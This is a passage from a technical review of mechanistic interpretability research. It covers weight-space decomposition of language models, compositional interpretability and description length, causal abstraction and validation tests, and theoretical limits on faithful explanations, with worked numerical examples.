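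The claim therefore needs no experiment, and it also applies to Anthropic's graphs. Nobody can use such a graph to calculate a model's answer to a new prompt without running the model.

The missing rules lie mostly in the MLP neurons and the attention softmax, where the effects of several pieces combine non-linearly. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that unrelated pieces should interact little, because interference between them would cause errors. They roughly measured how often pieces affect the same neurons on the same tokens, and found the result encouraging but far from definitive.

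### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece is described correctly, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed one piece's write direction so that it promotes the letter "o". As intended, the edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

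Bushnaq and colleagues measured the side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text in general, and compared the edit with a small trained update to the same matrix. An update trained on 10 examples balanced success against side effects better than the edit did near the emoticons, but worse on text in general. An update trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both. They call their example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. The edit supports their account of the piece it changed, but is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

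### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, and the largest language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) proposes decomposing only the parts of a model that a chosen set of inputs uses. Everything else goes into Δ, which becomes a catch-all component for each matrix. The pieces must reproduce the output on the chosen inputs even when an adversarial search removes the catch-all, which stays in place on other text.

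They tested this on the same four-layer model with CSS, a language for styling web pages. The targeted version used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. Its adversarial divergence was 0.45, lower than that of the full decomposition, but CSS is much more uniform than the Pile. A model made of these pieces alone had a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

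The saving comes from explaining less of the model. Mechanisms that CSS does not use stay unexplained in the catch-all, and the 1,638 pieces describe only what their mechanisms do on CSS. The method may also merge two mechanisms into one piece if they always act together on the chosen inputs. For two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", it found 77 pieces, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs.

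These two prompts also provide a small test of whether separate explanations can be merged. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for each prompt separately and for both together. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 69 closely matched a piece from at least one separate decomposition: 18 from "numpy" only, 19 from "pandas" only, and 32 from both. We would expect this if explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole, but two nearly identical prompts are an easy case.

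Swapping the write directions of pieces specific to two prompts made a 12-layer model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training did not optimise for such swaps, so this result is stronger evidence than good reconstruction. Pieces found without the catch-all and the ordinary text also reproduced the two completions, but removing those pieces had heavy side effects elsewhere.

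### Backups and competing splits

Neither version reliably finds redundant mechanisms. Suppose mechanisms A and B can each produce the answer alone. A split that marks A as needed and B as unnecessary will pass every test, because the adversarial search can remove only pieces not marked as needed. The search never removes A, so it never shows that B would take over.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers that could each do the same copying task, and their method missed many of the redundant pieces. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, but not in the 12-layer model. They say nobody has yet solved it for full decomposition either. Merging the separate explanations would not recover a redundant piece that is missing from all of them.

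The pieces also vary from run to run. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the full decomposition with different random seeds, the best-matching write directions had an average similarity of 0.48 and the read directions 0.52. A score of 1 means identical, and untrained pieces score about 0.13. Ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81. Some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism that needs two rank-one pieces can be divided between them in many ways that give the same sum.

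Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct set of mechanisms, and think there may be many equally faithful sets. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found several explanations that perfectly fitted their tiny XOR network. If a network does have many such sets, an analyst can safely merge explanations that use pieces from the same run, but the argument does not cover merging explanations from different runs. Sharkey is an author of both papers, so the targeted results are not an independent check on the method.

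## Compositional interpretability: rules for combining explanations of parts

Robustness to removals helps an analyst decide when to merge explanations that use the same pieces of a model. Compositional interpretability is a more general, still mostly theoretical proposal for how explanations should combine. It requires the explanation of a whole model to follow from explanations of its parts and a description of how those parts connect.

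### Boxes, wires and meanings

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) introduced the proposal using string diagrams, a notation from category theory, which is the mathematics of processes and how they combine. Each box in a diagram stands for a process, and each wire for something that passes between processes. A recurrent network, for example, is drawn as a row of identical boxes, each taking in one item and the state from the previous box.

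The diagram fixes only a model's structure. The model's semantics are what the boxes compute, such as multiplication by a particular matrix. An interpretation attaches human terms to both. In a model of images, for example, a wire might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. A transformer can also be drawn as a diagram, but its attention heads usually come without such meaning. Tull and colleagues leave open how to train models whose structure is meaningful.

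Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the idea to networks that are already trained. If part f feeds part g, then ideally

explanation of (f, then g) = (explanation of f), then (explanation of g)

They also require an explanation based on a part's place in the diagram to agree with one based on the function it computes. An analyst who uses only the diagram may give a part a label that doesn't match what it does, or give different labels to two parts that compute the same thing. An analyst who uses only the function of the whole model describes what the model does but not how.

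These rules still allow empty explanations, such as calling every part "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require explanations to be faithful, meaning that someone can rebuild each part's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance.

### Two parts in sequence

Suppose the first part of a model doubles a number, and the second answers yes if the result is at least 10. If both explanations are exact, they combine into a correct explanation of the whole model, which answers yes to numbers of at least 5.

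Now suppose the first part really computes 2x − 0.1. The explanation "it doubles the number" is never wrong by more than 0.1, and the explanation of the second part is still exact.

| Input | Real output of the first part | Real answer | Output predicted by doubling | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9 | no | 8 | no |
| 5 | 9.9 | no | 10 | yes |
| 6 | 11.9 | yes | 12 | yes |

With a tolerance of 0.1, both explanations pass, but the combined explanation gives the wrong answer for 5. How often it is wrong depends on the inputs. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 10, it is wrong only from 5 to 5.05, or 0.5% of the time. If they are whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, it is wrong 10% of the time.

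Gauderis and colleagues write that rebuilding every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole, which is true if the explanations are exact. If they are only accurate to within a tolerance, there must also be a limit on how much each part can magnify an error, like the one in the crosscoder proofs. A threshold has no such limit. Gauderis and colleagues do not bound the accumulated error, and such errors badly affected the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues tested.

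### Counting the length of an explanation

Many explanations can satisfy these rules, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the most concise among those that are faithful enough. They measure conciseness by compositional description length, in bits:

total = L(diagram) + sum over parts of L(function of the part) + L(interpretation of the parts)

The first two terms measure how much it takes to describe the model's structure and what its parts compute. The last measures how much it takes to translate the parts into human terms, which depends on the reader.

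Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is never less than the length of the shortest description of the explanation. The diagram and the functions of the parts are enough to reconstruct what the whole model computes, and the interpretation turns that into the explanation. The three together are therefore one description of the explanation, though there may be a shorter one.

An analyst can try to reduce the total length by restructuring the model without changing its outputs. This helps only if it saves at least as many bits in the model's description as it adds to the interpretation. For example, splitting a part would increase the total by 20 bits if it saved 80 bits in the description but added 100 to the interpretation.

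The 2026 paper reports no experiment. It illustrates the first two terms with a hand count for a linear model that classifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

| Structure | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, both connected to a shared box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
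| The same, without the connection from the shared box to colour | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Removing the connection in the last row eliminates both wiring and weights, so it shortens the description however many bits each takes. Whether the last row has a shorter description than the single box depends on those bit counts. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the single box would have the shortest description, at 2,288 bits against 2,320 for the last row. Gauderis and colleagues call their encoding naive and say that the direction of the change matters more than the constants. An even shorter structure than the last row is possible. Because the model is linear, the two boxes on the animal path could be merged into one with 64 weights instead of 136, reducing the total to 1,136 bits at 16 bits per box or wire.

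Also by definition, the explanation of the whole model depends only on what the model computes, so restructuring the model exactly does not change it. Restructuring does shorten the derivation of that explanation from the parts. This helps someone who wants to know how the model works, but only if the new parts are easy to interpret.

Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee this if the method of counting bits always gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. The guarantee follows almost immediately from that condition, so the difficulty is in finding such a method. They suggest favouring properties such as sparsity because they conjecture that people can understand most of a capable model's important behaviour. If the conjecture is false for some model, they expect the search to find no successful compression.

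The framework also lets us compare existing methods by how closely the parts of an explanation must match the parts of the model. Explanations in terms of attention heads keep the original structure, so they cannot isolate a mechanism spread over several heads. Transcoders that each replace one block must match that block, so they miss mechanisms that span layers. Attribution graphs need to match only the output of the whole model, which allows more natural parts but makes it harder to tie a claim to a specific part of the original model.

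### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction, an older standard, treats an explanation as an algorithm with named intermediate values. Changing these values must have the same effects as making the corresponding changes inside the model.

Suppose the proposed algorithm adds three numbers by computing s = a + b and then s + c. For 1, 2 and 3 it gives 6. If we replace s with its value for 4, 5 and 6, which is 9, the algorithm gives 12. An analyst makes the same swap in the network by taking the internal state that is supposed to hold s from the run on 4, 5 and 6 and patching it into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the explanation is right, the network should also answer 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

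A value such as s is rarely stored in its own neurons. Analysts therefore apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, to the whole internal state, swap some of the resulting numbers, and reverse the transformation. Most analysts allow only linear maps.

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed, whereas Gauderis and colleagues look for a structure from which to propose one. The two approaches are compatible, since measuring the faithfulness of each part on altered internal states as well as ordinary ones would make that measurement a causal test.

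### Testing every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose testing the intermediate steps directly. They treat the model and the explanation as two programs with the same number of steps. One function translates the model's internal state into the terms of the explanation, and another translates back. They then define four tests, which they call axioms, and apply each of them to every step:

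| Test | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs both programs from the start to this step and compares their states |
| Component equivalence | Starts both from the model's real state before this step and compares the results |
| Prefix replaceability | Replaces the model's steps up to this one with the explanation's and checks the final output |
| Component replaceability | Replaces only this step and checks the final output |

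An explanation passes with error rate ε if each test fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The prefix tests are necessary because separate steps can be wrong on different inputs. If each of 10 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on 50%, and with 20 steps it could be wrong on every input even if it passes every component test. In the doubling example, replacing the first part with exact doubling changes the answer for the input 5, so 5 would count as an error in both replaceability tests.

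Palumbo and colleagues tried the tests on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables, so there are 32 ways to assign true and false. The model is right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer check the formula under various assignments, and the model answers yes if any of these neurons is active enough.

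The neurons are described in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other uses small decision trees, which can also express that an assignment makes a neuron less active. The table gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for each error rate.

| Test at the 34 neurons | Decision trees | Simpler lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pattern of active neurons is wrong | 18.2% | 30.9% |
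| Final output changes when the explanation replaces all steps so far | 1.28% | 0.29% |

The simpler lists describe the neurons less accurately but reproduce the output better. An analyst who checked only the output would choose the worse account of what happens inside the model.

Some of the accuracy also comes from the translation. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but translating back sets every active neuron to 2. Without this boost, the errors in the last row rise to 24.9% and 13.5%. A similar problem came up when Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier explanation of a transformer that adds modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, but it failed on every input when they instead rounded the state at the second step to one decimal place.

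### Different accounts that pass the same tests

Méloux and colleagues' XOR network had several perfect explanations, and a simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a step in a model stores 1/x for a positive number x, and a rival explanation is that it stores x. The 2024 preprint of *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* notes in an appendix that swapping internal values between runs cannot distinguish the two explanations, because each value determines the other. The four axioms can distinguish them only if the translation is restricted, for example to linear functions, since no straight line passes through more than two points on the curve 1/x.

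The appendix adds that an explanation can be wrong about both members of an OR pair and still pass the tests, because they replace only one part at a time. The paper proposes replacing parts in every combination, but says nobody can do this efficiently yet.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction can match any network to any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted. The proof requires fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different internal states and that each possible output results from some internal state. Roughly speaking, an unrestricted map can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. It can identify the input from the internal state, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an internal state that makes the network do the same.

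They also showed this experimentally with language models that had random weights and so could not do any task. With non-linear maps, these models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification. The smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task either, could also be aligned with it.

Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it may miss information that a model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to balance the complexity of the map against its accuracy. They did find that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the map's complexity can be informative even when its accuracy is perfect. Compositional description length would count the map's complexity towards the length of the interpretation. This is a sensible way to penalise complicated maps, but the analyst still has to choose how to count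 the bits and how much error to allow.

### How long a perfect explanation must be

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that a model and its explanation cannot satisfy four conditions at once: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Completely faithful means that a fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. For an input x and an output y,

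−log Q(y | x) + L + 2 log(L + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x, L is the length of the explanation in bits, and C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c is the same for every model, input and output. The inequality also holds on average over any distribution of inputs and outputs.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities, and then needs only about −log Q(y | x) more bits to specify y. The explanation and these extra bits together produce y from x, so their total length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. If that program is 10,000 bits long and the model's loss on y is 4,000 bits, the explanation needs at least about 6,000 bits, ignoring the constant, or roughly 850 characters of plain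 text.

The theorem applies to any model that runs on a computer and does not assume a particular type of explanation. It does not cover explanations that are only approximately faithful, and nobody can calculate C in general. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A program can produce y by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. For a one-page answer, the theorem therefore requires at most about a page of explanation. The requirement can be higher if the explanation must also cover the model's internal values, which Suzuki and Wang allow for by adding them to the output. A complete explanation of a large language model would probably be far too long to read, but this theorem doesn't establish that for ordinary answers.

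### Finding the inputs that matter

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, prove a positive result about a much more modest kind of explanation. Theirs is a set of at most k input features that largely determines a model's yes-or-no answer. To score a set, they take two random inputs that agree on those features and ask how often the model gives them different answers. If the answers count as +1 and −1, then

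error = (1 − W) ÷ 2

Inputs that have the same values on the chosen features form a group. W is the average, over all groups, of the square of the group's average answer.

Suppose a model answers yes when two yes-or-no features are equal. If the set contains only one of them, half the answers in each group are +1 and half are −1, so W is 0 and the error is 50%, no better than with an empty set. If the set contains both, W is 1 and the error is 0. In a greedy search that adds the best single feature at each step, adding either of these features first does not reduce the error.

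Koriche and Bounia's algorithm estimates the effects of combinations of features, discards features with little influence, and tries every set of up to k of the remaining features. They prove that it finds, with any chosen probability below 1, a set whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible. The proof assumes that the model gives one of two answers, that each feature has a limited number of values, that the features are independent, and that every value has some chance of occurring. The analyst must also be able to run the model on any input.

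Earlier work had shown that finding the best small set for a single input is intractable in general for neural networks. Explaining all inputs is easier than explaining one because the global set only has to work well on average, so it may explain any particular answer poorly.

When the answer depended on a hidden combination of features, the algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs, while greedy search found it in only 7 of the 120 runs where the combination had at least two features. The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features, where the algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy search in 211. Greedy search's error on these datasets was never more than 0.018 above the minimum. For sets of five features, the algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes on these datasets, while greedy search took less than a second.

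None of this carries over easily to language models, because words in a text are not independent and the number of model runs grows with c²ᵏ for k features that can each take c values. For three yes-or-no features this factor is 64, but for three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 it is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Even where the method works, it identifies which inputs determine the answer but not how the model combines them.
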